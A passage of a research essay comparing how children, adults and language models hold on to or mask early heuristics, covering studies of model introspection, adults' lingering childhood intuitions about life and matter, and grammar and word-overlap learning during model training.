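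Decades later, McClelland conceded part of the point, writing that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith seem to have been right that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. His colleague Andrew Lampinen had by then built a system in which a pattern of activity sets the connections of a second network. The system could transform the pattern for winning a game into one for losing it, and after practice on some games it could do this for others. But Lampinen built the system to do this, whereas Karmiloff-Smith believed that children rework their knowledge on their own.

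### Language models that can state rules

Language models can put rules into words, so they seem to have what McClelland's network lacked. But their training doesn't resemble redescription, which happens after success, because it adjusts parameters in response to prediction errors. Weight decay can keep reshaping a network after its answers are right, but that doesn't turn a skill into an explanation. A model may have learned the explanation from text and the skill from examples, with no connection between them.

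*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this is common. Seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply them. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, explanation develops from mastery, but these models could explain concepts they had not mastered. Giving a model the rule does not fully solve the problem either. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to check whether all the numbers in a list are positive by assuming that they are, reading from left to right, and changing the answer on reaching a counterexample. The instructions helped with short and medium-length lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew longer. A model that correctly states when a heuristic fails may therefore still be using it.

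The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a model follows a rule but doesn't report it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes. The share of answers that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Yet when asked what it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the model named fewer of the five than before training. This doesn't necessarily mean that it lacked access to the rule. It also became much less likely to mention these ingredients when asked what a chef would use, so the training may have suppressed the words themselves. The model's account of what it would use still predicted its choices with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient.

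Other experiments come closer to redescription. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had randomly chosen weights for five features, such as ceiling height, and the training examples showed only the choices. When asked for the weights, the model gave numbers that correlated at 0.54 with those that guided its choices. Before this training, its answers correlated with those weights at only 0.10, so common sense cannot explain the result.

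Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed the same kind of training in a model with 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Atkinson and colleagues then used the two versions to make 32 pairs of models that all chose well but differed in how accurately they reported. The parts of the network that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped much more in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

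This is good evidence that similar performance can rest on different mechanisms, and that accurate reports can emerge after the skill they describe. It does not show that success drives the change, because training was still correcting errors and the choices were still improving. The model had also learned to talk about preferences long before, so it only needed to connect a new skill to an old one. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of this recovery in its reports. Size was not the only obstacle, since a 14-billion-parameter model reported far better when they trained only its earlier layers.

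Larger models also seem better at putting their implicit knowledge of grammar into explicit answers. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the grammatical knowledge implicit in the probabilities that models give to sentences with the answers they give when asked. For the languages with the most training data, the gap in accuracy shrank from 47 percentage points in a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 7 points in one with 27 billion. But the ability to judge a sentence is different from knowledge of how the judgment was reached. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior in nine kinds of test, and the predictions were barely related to what the models did. Showing the models the exact test items helped, but asking about AI agents in general then worked just as well as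 asking about the model itself. The most advanced models were no better at predicting their own behavior in particular.

There is better evidence that the rules a model writes out while solving a problem govern its answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied three successive versions of a model as it added numbers step by step. In the final version, trained with reinforcement learning, blocking access to written statements about carried digits changed the model's later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did. Reasoning written by that version also led all three versions to more accurate answers. Dalton could also read the carried digits from the model's internal activity, but attempts to alter them there rarely changed the answer as expected. The written carries therefore had a clearer influence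 than the internal ones, though Dalton does not rule out that heuristics also contributed.

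## Childhood intuitions in educated adults and scientists

Young children often judge whether something is alive by whether it moves, so they think that the sun and the wind are alive and that flowers and trees are not. This heuristic works for most animals and most household objects. By the age of about ten, most children understand life in terms of processes such as eating, breathing and growing, and they stop making these mistakes. Shtulman (2014), in *Science v. Intuition*, argues that intuition "can be overridden but not overwritten", even in professional scientists, whereas psychologists had long assumed that the new understanding replaced the old one. If Shtulman is right, the heuristic is masked. Much of the evidence for this comes from how long adults take to answer questions they get right.

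### Rocks, numbers, fire and air

Andrew Shtulman, a psychologist at Occidental College, and his student Joshua Valcarcel had people judge short statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements came in sets of four.

| Statement | Intuition | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks are composed of matter | True | True |
| Numbers are composed of matter | False | False |
| Fire is composed of matter | True | False |
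| Air is composed of matter | False | True |

Children tend to think that anything they can see or touch is matter, so they include fire and exclude air. If adults still have this idea, they should be slower and less accurate on true-or-false statements about whether fire and air are matter than on those about rocks and numbers; otherwise, they should find fire and air no harder. The statements all use the same wording, and half are true, so always answering "true" gives no advantage.

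In their main study, from 2012, 150 students judged 200 statements in ten fields, from astronomy to fractions. Bonar reports in *Science Fact or Fiction* that the students were slower and less accurate in every field when intuition and science conflicted. The delay averaged almost half a second, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. Of the 50 concepts covered, 43 showed signs of conflict.

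*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) reports results for an earlier group of 65 students. On statements about matter, the students were right 90% of the time when intuition and science agreed and 61% when they disagreed, and their answers took 3.25 and 3.65 seconds respectively. Across all ten fields, the accuracy figures average 84% and 63%. But on statements about evolution and mechanics where intuition and science disagreed, the students scored 47% and 50%, no better than guessing. Many of them may never have learned the science in those fields, in which case their errors do not show that an old idea persisted after they learned a new one.

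Shtulman and Valcarcel expected ideas that children give up early to interfere less than those they give up as teenagers. The accuracy gap was slightly smaller for the early ideas, at 19 percentage points against 23. The response times are inconclusive because the paper's text gives a shorter delay for the early ideas, but its averages for the individual fields imply a longer one.

### Forty more years of practice

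If old intuitions fade with disuse, older people should show less conflict between intuition and science. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the 200 statements to 104 younger adults (mean age 19.6) and 48 older adults (mean age 65.1). When intuition and science disagreed, accuracy fell by 18 points in the younger group and 16 in the older group, and responses slowed by 0.36 seconds in the younger group and 0.69 in the older group.

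The older adults were slower on everything, so their longer delay does not mean that intuitions strengthen with age. Fractions, with a delay of 2.11 seconds, also raised their average a great deal, perhaps because many of them had not compared fractions for decades. Still, nothing suggests that the conflict had faded.

The older adults included some professors.

| Group | People | Drop in accuracy | Delay |
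|---|---|---|---|
| Science professors | 10 | 9 points | 0.46 s |
| Humanities professors | 11 | 13 points | 0.82 s |
| Others | 27 | 20 points | 0.72 s |

Shtulman and Harrington treat the three delays as comparable because the differences were not statistically significant. But ten science professors are too few to show that scientific training makes no difference, and their delay was about a third shorter than that of non-professors. The professors also answered questions on topics from genetics to waves, most of them outside their own subjects. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, acknowledge that this mismatch between questions and expertise affects several studies of scientists.

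### Other reasons for a slow answer

A delay shows that a statement is harder to judge, but an old intuition is only one possible reason. People may just be less used to hearing "alive" said of a willow than of a tiger. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested this with 134 students, who each judged 400 statements about life and matter. They counted how often each statement's main words appeared in the same published documents. They also had students rate how well each thing fitted the childhood idea, for example whether it moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings.

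The ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy and 26% of the variation in speed, while the word counts explained 10% and 5%. So unfamiliar word pairings are probably not the main cause, though Shtulman and Legare admit that their word counts were a crude measure. The ratings also have a problem, because they may partly reflect how typical each thing is. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is, but this need not mean that they once believed penguins were not birds. A willow may likewise just be a less typical living thing than a crocodile.

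Another possibility is that people learn counterintuitive facts less thoroughly. Shtulman replies that the most accurate participants in the 2012 study showed the most conflict, the opposite of what we would expect from poor learning. Later results support him less. In Shtulman and Legare's study, students who had taken more science courses judged the conflicting statements slightly faster, and the science professors had the shortest delay of the older groups.

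Some of the statements are also debatable. "Fire is composed of matter" counts as false, although a flame is mostly hot gas. "Ice has heat" counts as true, although physicists usually define heat as energy passing from one thing to another. A person who knows more science may hesitate longer over these statements, which could explain why the best students were slow.

A simpler experiment avoids most of these problems. In work described by Shtulman and Young, Patrice Potvin and colleagues showed adults a wooden ball and a lead ball and asked which was more likely to float. People took longer when the wooden ball was larger than when the balls were the same size. The materials and the right answer were the same in both cases, so neither rare words nor poor learning can explain the delay. The delay suggests that the heuristic "big things sink" still influenced people somewhat. However, any difference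 in size might slow people down, and testing a small wooden ball beside a large lead one would help to settle whether it does.

Even if something from childhood survives, it may be many separate beliefs, some of them wrong, rather than a whole theory. Shtulman and Harrington think theories are more likely because most concepts in each field showed a delay. This is weak support because they chose the concepts from known misconceptions, and unconnected misconceptions would produce the same result. Which of the two survives matters little for the question of masking.

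### Lessons that raise accuracy but not speed

Shtulman and Young tried to reduce the conflict. They reasoned that people who learned to go straight to the scientific answer would become both more accurate and faster. If both answers still came to mind and people only became better at choosing between them, accuracy would rise but the delay could remain.

In Shtulman and Young's first experiment, 100 students saw a picture between statements. One group saw scientific images, such as force diagrams before statements about weight, another saw everyday images, such as barbells, and a third saw only a cross. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high with scientific images as in either of the other groups, but students answered no faster. The scientific images helped about equally whether or not intuition and science disagreed, so they may just have made people more careful. Shtulman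 and Young doubt this because people were no less accurate with everyday images than with the cross.

The second experiment is more convincing. Shtulman and Young gave 138 students a seven-minute lesson about either life or matter and tested them on both topics before and after, using new examples the second time. On the topic they had studied, accuracy on conflicting statements rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap between conflicting and other statements shrank from 10 points to 4. The gap did not shrink for the other topic, so the lesson must have helped. The delay fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but the drop was about the same for both topics, which suggests it came from practice with the task.

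Shtulman and Young conclude that people have to resolve the conflict each time it arises. Masking predicts this if the lesson strengthened the right answer without weakening the wrong one. But strengthening one of two competing answers should usually also shorten the conflict, so masking does not quite predict a constant delay. Perhaps the students had learned to check unusual cases against a definition, such as whether a thing contains atoms, which would take time even if no intuition opposed the answer. The effect of years of practice also cannot be judged from a seven-minute lesson, especially when one session of practice shortened the delay by more than a quarter.

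Children respond to such lessons in much the same way. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, taught 142 children aged 5 to 12. The children's accuracy on conflicting statements in the topic they studied rose by about 9 points, but they answered no faster. They also tried brain teasers with a tempting wrong answer, such as "What do cows drink?" Those who did better on these were more accurate before the lesson and learned more from it, regardless of age. Resisting a first impression may therefore be part of the skill, though the correlation could have other causes.

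Feeney and Travers (2018), in *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially*, tested whether intuition comes first and science then overrides it. They tracked the mouse cursor while people answered 200 questions in ten fields. People were again slower when intuition and science disagreed, but intuition did not affect the cursor's path any earlier than science did. Both answers seem to become available at about the same time. This is still compatible with masking, which does not depend on which answer comes first.

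### Physicists in a brain scanner

Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) tested scientists on their own subject in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*. They scanned the brains of 25 people with physics doctorates, who judged 128 statements, half about physics and half about biology. Each statement that conflicted with a common misconception was paired with one on the same concept that did not, and the two sets were equally long and easy to read.

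| | Correct, no conflict | Correct, conflict | Time, no conflict | Time, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96% | 81% | 3.54 s | 4.18 s |
| Biology | 90% | 76% | 3.18 s | 3.46 s |

Lack of expertise cannot explain the results for physics. The delay was more than twice as long in physics as in biology, which is odd if training weakens intuitions. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues note that they did not match the physics statements to the biology ones, and suggest that physicists reason more deeply about their own subject. If so, part of the delay comes from extra thought rather than from suppressing a wrong answer.

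Conflicting statements produced more activity in several frontal brain regions, including two that other studies link to holding back a response. This is weak evidence that the physicists were holding back an intuition, because these regions also serve other purposes. One is also involved in working memory and in switching between tasks, which any difficult statement might require. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues urge considerable caution about this inference.

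They had also expected more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with detecting errors and conflict, but found it only for biology, not for physics. Kevin Dunbar and colleagues had earlier seen such activity in people who correctly judged films of falling balls, and Shtulman takes it as a sign of a hidden belief that heavier objects fall faster. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that physicists were still suppressing intuitions about physics but felt surer of their answers. That may be right, but if the theory fits both the presence and the absence of this activity, neither result supports it much.

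A better way to detect suppression is to test whether it slows the next answer, as Roell and colleagues did with decimals. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues cite a similar experiment with arithmetic word problems, in which experts in mathematics were slowed, but less than other people. The delay supports masking more directly than the scans do, and its smaller size in experts suggests that the heuristic had become weaker or easier to suppress.

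### Experts in a hurry

Masking also predicts that hurrying will bring back some intuitive answers, just as it makes adults overregularize more verbs.

In *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill asked students and biology professors to decide quickly whether things were alive. Both groups had more trouble with plants than with animals, but the effect was smaller in the professors, so expertise helped. According to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, the professors were not much better than the students with nonliving things such as clouds and rivers. These results fit masking, but they do not show that time pressure caused the errors. Plants could also be harder than animals because they are less typical living things, just as penguins are harder than robins to classify as birds.

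Children often accept explanations that give nature a purpose, such as "moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion". Physical scientists normally reject them, but in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston found that scientists under time pressure accepted more of these unwarranted explanations than scientists without a time limit. Bostonia's *The Natural Design Default* (2013) reports that 80 scientists at universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT took part.

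Having less time shifted the answers toward the childhood idea, which is better evidence of masking than a delay is. The comparison did not require the scientists to be experts on moss, since both groups judged the same kind of statement. But a hurried reader might notice that moss does protect soil, miss the claim that this is why it grows there, and so accept the sentence without believing that nature has purposes.

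Specialist training seems to add little protection. In a follow-up that The Psychologist describes, humanities academics also accepted more of these explanations when they had to hurry. They accepted fewer than college students did, but no more than physical scientists did.

### Alzheimer's disease

Some people with Alzheimer's disease return to childhood ideas even when they have plenty of time. When Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon asked patients what it means for something to be alive, the patients mentioned movement more often than eating, breathing or growing. When asked for examples of living things, they almost always named animals but rarely plants. They also tended to say that the sun and wind are alive and that flowers and trees are not. Healthy people of the same age mostly gave biological answers. In a study by Tania Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik, patients were more likely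 than healthy older adults to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water, and to prefer this to a physical explanation.

This evidence is especially useful because the questions were open-ended. In a true-or-false test, a confused person who guesses will be wrong about half the time, and every mistake on a statement where childhood intuition and science conflict will look like the childhood idea. Guessing between two options cannot explain why someone who is asked what life is answers that living things move.

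Shtulman interprets this as a sign that the disease weakens patients' ability to suppress intuitions they had all along. But Zaitchik and Solomon found that the patients had no trouble with questions about physical objects that made similar demands on their thinking. This makes general confusion an unlikely explanation and also counts against a general loss of self-control. The patients may instead have lost some of their knowledge of biology. Harvard Magazine describes Zaitchik's work this way and adds that healthy people aged 65 to 81 often misjudged airplanes, watches and bicycles as alive because they move.

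Under either explanation, the childhood idea could have survived and taken over when suppression failed or when the knowledge that outweighed it was lost. Patients may also have lost the idea long ago and formed it again, because a person who has forgotten biology can still see that dogs run and stones lie still. The studies did not follow the same people from childhood, so they cannot rule this out.

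### Why an old intuition might last

Adults have everyday reasons to keep these ideas. The sun appears to cross the sky, and people still speak of sunrise. A coat feels as if it produces heat, and treating it as a source of warmth leads to sensible decisions about what to wear. Movement is still a good clue that an animal is nearby.

If people kept an idea for such purposes and never applied it elsewhere, that would be narrowing. *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* notes that people sometimes use competing explanations for different aspects of the same thing, such as blaming witchcraft for a disease that only looks like AIDS. The experiments with hurried scientists and floating balls suggest that the separation is often incomplete. Adults who know that size doesn't determine whether a ball floats can still take longer to answer when the wooden ball is bigger.

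## Grammar during language model training: from word frequency to syntax

Researchers can track a language model's learning more closely than a child's, because they can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training and give each copy the same test. These tests show that models first learn to predict common words, then common phrases, and only later follow rules of grammar.

### Frequent words, then frequent phrases

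*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) measures how well three simple heuristics account for a model's predictions. They rate a word by how frequent it is in the training text, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. After "She seasoned the soup with salt and", for example, frequency favors "the", the preceding four words favor "pepper", and similarity of meaning favors any word related to food.

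They tested 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, the standard design for language models, but they included two other designs. The test used about 78,000 words, in sentences that did not appear in the training data. For each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues found the weights a, b and c that best reproduced the model's own predictions:

log-probability of the word = a × log frequency + b × log sequence probability + c × similarity + constant

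The weights changed in the same order in every model, although the timing varied.

| Stage | Weight on frequency | Weight on five-word sequences | Variation explained by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Rises steeply | Near zero or slightly negative | Peaks at 86% to 98% |
| Middle | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Late | Levels off | Levels off | Stays above 50% |

Similarity of meaning mattered from early in training through to the end. In larger models, the weight on frequency fell further and the weight on sequences rose further. But Michaelov and colleagues stress that the weight on frequency did not fall to zero, and they conclude that even the largest models still overrate common words.

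This conclusion is less certain than the measurements. A sequence such as "soup with salt and pepper" may appear only a few times even in a huge collection of text, so its count is unreliable, and a good predictor should also consider how common "pepper" is in general. Giving some weight to word frequency may therefore be reasonable. Even a perfect model's predictions would correlate with all three measures, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of a model's behavior comes from heuristics. The drop in fit is more informative. It was greatest in the largest Pythia models, at a stage when they were already beating smaller ones on standard tests, so they must have been using something that the three measures do not capture.

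### A simple predictor inside a finished model

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked inside models for an even simpler heuristic, which predicts the next token from the current token alone. They searched for a small set of parameters that would still make such predictions with almost all the others set to zero. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this set contained only 0.17% of the parameters they searched. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those based on counts of token pairs, compared with 0.63 for the whole model. Across models of different sizes, the match stopped improving once the set reached about 10 million parameters, so the heuristic takes up a smaller share of a larger model.

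The small set of parameters was at its best more than 2,000 training steps after the whole model's predictions had most resembled the pair counts, so the mechanism was still improving after the model's predictions had begun to diverge from those counts. Later the mechanism became less compact. The best 500,000 parameters reached a correlation of 0.949 after 4,000 steps but 0.919 at the end of training, perhaps because the model had begun to reuse some of them for more complex predictions.

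When Chang and Bergen switched off the small set of parameters in finished models, the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Switching off a random set of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models still depend on these parameters, but it is less clear that they use them for this heuristic, because such a search can assemble a predictor from parts that normally do something else. Chang and Bergen even found fairly good predictors in untrained networks, especially after giving those networks the word representations of trained ones.

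### The athlete near the bikes

A grammar test can reveal which heuristic a model follows if researchers separate the sentences on which heuristics disagree. Michaelov and Arnett (2025) did this for subject-verb agreement in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*. Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The athlete near the bikes". A model that goes by frequency always chooses "is", the more common word. A model that goes by the nearest noun chooses "are" because "bikes" is plural. Only a model that identifies the subject gets all four combinations of singular and plural nouns right.

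| Start of sentence | Correct verb | By word frequency | By nearest noun | By subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | is | Right | Right | Right |
| The athlete near the bikes | is | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The athletes near the bikes | are | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The athletes near the bike | are | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Average accuracy | | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters went through roughly these stages. At first they almost always preferred "is". Between about steps 128 and 512, they started to get sentences like the third one right and sentences like the second one wrong. After that they improved on all four. Performance on "The athlete near the bikes" followed a U-shaped curve, like children's use of "went". The average hardly shows this, because a model that swaps one heuristic for the other still scores 50%.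 The swap is also easy to miss because it happens by about step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training.

The way models split words into tokens supports this explanation. Some verbs, such as "admires", take up two tokens, so the model has to look back two tokens from the verb's ending to reach the noun. The nearest noun generally began to influence these verbs later, as expected if models learn to use short sequences before longer ones.

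Michaelov and Arnett recorded only which verb the models preferred, so their results don't show what happened to the nearest-noun heuristic. But they cite studies in which trained models, like people, made more mistakes when the nearest noun and the subject differed in number. The heuristic may still bias the models toward the wrong verb, which would mean it is only masked, or the models may sometimes mistake the nearest noun for the subject.

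Such dips also occur in areas of grammar other than agreement. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) tracked how ten models' scores on the BLiMP test changed during training. BLiMP has 67 sets of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In four models with 3 million to 11 million parameters, 12% of the learning curves were U-shaped. In six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which were also trained on far more data, only 4% were. More than a fifth of the curves in both groups ended lower after an early peak or never settled. Yet when they averaged the curves for each area of grammar, the largest model's curves mostly rose quickly and then stayed level.

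The 4% is probably too low. Bunzeck and Zarrieß used only ten checkpoints from the first 10% of training (about 14,000 steps for Pythia), so they could easily have missed dips as brief as the one before step 512. They also classified the curves partly by eye.

### Suppressing attention to syntax

These studies observed training without changing it, but Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened in the training of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. To fill in "nests" in "builds ugly nests", BERT can use "builds" and "ugly", which are grammatically linked to the missing word. Some of its attention heads come to specialize in such links. In ordinary training, this specialization appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in prediction error between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and scores on BLiMP jumped soon afterward.

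To find out whether the pattern causes the improvement in grammar, Chen and colleagues changed what the model was trained to minimize:

training error = prediction error + λ × attention to grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalizes the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. The table compares the models after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to syntax | Prediction error | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
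| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training harmed the model's grammar. But its 67% accuracy is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have handled some sentences in other ways. Encouraging the pattern did not improve grammar and made the model much worse at predicting words.

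When attention to syntax was suppressed, prediction error fell sharply at about step 6,000, and for a while the model predicted words better than a model trained without the suppression. Chen and colleagues infer that it had adopted a competing strategy that attention to syntax normally holds back. This strategy may use the whole sentence with little regard for which words are close together.

The order in which the strategies emerged mattered. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before step 6,000, attention to syntax appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. The usual surge in attention to syntax did not occur if they waited until the alternative strategy had taken hold. Lifting the penalty during the changeover produced the worst models.

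This makes it less plausible that models simply move from crude heuristics to syntax, since here attention to syntax was itself the easy strategy that displaced something useful. However, the benefit of delaying it was small and was no longer statistically significant after longer training. The evidence for competition is also indirect, because the penalty discouraged the heads from attending to some of the most informative words in the sentence for any purpose, and so may have interfered with more than syntax.

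### Word overlap in larger models

A model's number of parameters also affects how much it relies on heuristics. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared models of two sizes, the larger with about three times as many parameters. They fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, to judge whether one sentence implies another. An easy heuristic for this task is to answer yes if the sentences share most of their words.

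They then used part of HANS, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. The two sentences always share most of their words, but the first implies the second only half the time. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". RoBERTa is a later relative of BERT.

| Model | Passes through the fine-tuning data | Accuracy when overlap is right | Accuracy when overlap is wrong |
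|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT, smaller | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT, larger | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT, larger | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% |

More parameters and more training each made the models less dependent on word overlap, but ordinary test scores barely reflected this. After one pass through the training data, the larger RoBERTa scored 2 points higher than the smaller one on ordinary examples and 72 points higher on examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer.

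However, the smaller BERT largely stopped using the heuristic without learning when it fails or what to use instead. After six passes, it answered yes much less often, but its average accuracy on the two kinds of sentence was about 53%, compared with 50% after one pass.

The results were also weaker on other tasks. Bandel and colleagues asked models whether questions such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" mean the same thing. After six passes through the training data, the larger RoBERTa was right on only 24% of these misleading pairs and the smaller one on 22%. When models had to decide whether a passage answers a question, size helped, but further training made almost no difference.

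Later models mostly do better on these tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters do well on reworded questions of this kind but still lose accuracy on misleading versions of math and reading tests. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) gives results for several models on the word-overlap part of HANS. The best were 99%, from a model with 11 billion parameters, and 98%, from the far smaller DeBERTa-v3-base, so a model does not need billions of parameters to pass.

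Size seems to matter more when models learn the task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, all trained on the same amount of text, and found that the larger ones did better on HANS. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which was still no better than chance on HANS after 2 trillion tokens. The finished Llama 3.1 of that size did better, so more training data probably helps too.

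Other differences between models can outweigh size. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) asked models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule and a heuristic of moving the first auxiliary verb. A 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 with extra training on code avoided the heuristic more often than the ordinary 70-billion-parameter version. But Mueller and colleagues mostly compared different kinds of model, so they did not isolate the effect of size. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) offers a closer comparison, using models fine-tuned on reviews whose writing style revealed the answer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 relied on style more than the 7-billion-parameter version did.

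### What remains of the overlap heuristic

A model that no longer relies on word overlap may still detect it. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) pruned a fine-tuned BERT model in different ways while preserving as much of its ordinary behavior as possible. All the pruned versions, including some that failed on HANS almost completely, kept the same nine attention heads. Four of these heads link words that appear in both sentences. All nine were present before the full model began to do well on HANS.

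Switching off three of the heads cut accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 3.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. If the heads still favored the wrong answer, accuracy on the swapped sentences should have risen. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that heads the model began using later depend on these earlier ones. This makes sense, because a model has to identify which words appear in both sentences before it can check whether they play the same roles. The heuristic then survives as part of a better rule, in which overlap counts only if the roles match, so it has been narrowed more than masked.

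Chen and colleagues warn that an ablation can mislead if other parts of the network have learned to cancel the removed part's output. This might help explain the incoherent text in Chang and Bergen's experiment, but it does not fit the result for BERT. If newer heads had been cancelling an older bias toward answering yes, removing that bias should have made the model answer no too often, but it answered yes almost every time.

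One of the nine heads did fit the masking explanation. Switching it off raised accuracy from 33.0% to 41.1% on sentence pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the first does not imply the second. So a single network may reuse some parts of an old heuristic while outweighing others. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but caution that models with more than 7 billion parameters may work differently.

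### Why larger models learn rare tasks

Fewer than 0.1% of the examples in the fine-tuning data contradict the overlap heuristic, according to Bandel and colleagues, so a model has little opportunity to learn when it fails. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why a larger model can make better use of such rare examples. They begin with a simplified network that learns many tasks at once and has room for N features, where a feature is a piece of information that helps with a task. The value of a feature for reducing the network's overall error is

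frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task.

The best network of a given size keeps the N most valuable features. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by task frequency, the common task's first five features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data, while a network with room for five learns the rare task's most important feature.

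Small networks also struggle to learn rare tasks because, after they adjust their parameters to fit a rare example, updates for common tasks undo the change before the next rare example arrives. A larger network can learn the common tasks so well that they produce only weak updates, which leaves its progress on the rare task intact. To test this, Huang and colleagues held back examples of a rare task and presented them together after long gaps, without changing their total number. During each gap, small networks forgot most of what they had learned about the task, and larger ones forgot much less.

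Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, into which they inserted new tasks at controlled rates. One task was to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens and compare pairs of them. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they succeeded on pairs they had not seen, so they had not just memorized answers. In a model with 1 billion parameters, updates from ordinary text were almost unrelated to the changes the new task required. In a model with 20 million parameters, the updates often overlapped with those changes by chance, which made the learning signal much noisier.

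An earlier result of Bandel and colleagues fits this account. On sentences to which language models assign high probability, their larger models had only 4% to 8% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the smaller ones. On low-probability sentences, it was 15% to 33% lower. Huang and colleagues do not claim that interference is the whole explanation, since larger models may also represent more complex rules and learn more from each example. They also suggest that increasing a task's frequency in the training data could be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger.

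In the simplified network, the larger version keeps every feature of the smaller one and adds new ones. Adding parameters can therefore supply a missing correct mechanism without deleting the old heuristic. But the tasks in that network are unrelated, so a new feature never contradicts an old one or makes it redundant. In language, word order and word overlap can give opposite answers to the same question. The theory does not predict whether training would then weaken the overlap heuristic, build on it as BERT did, or leave it in place but outweighed.

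## Arithmetic: memorized answers, algorithms and collections of heuristics

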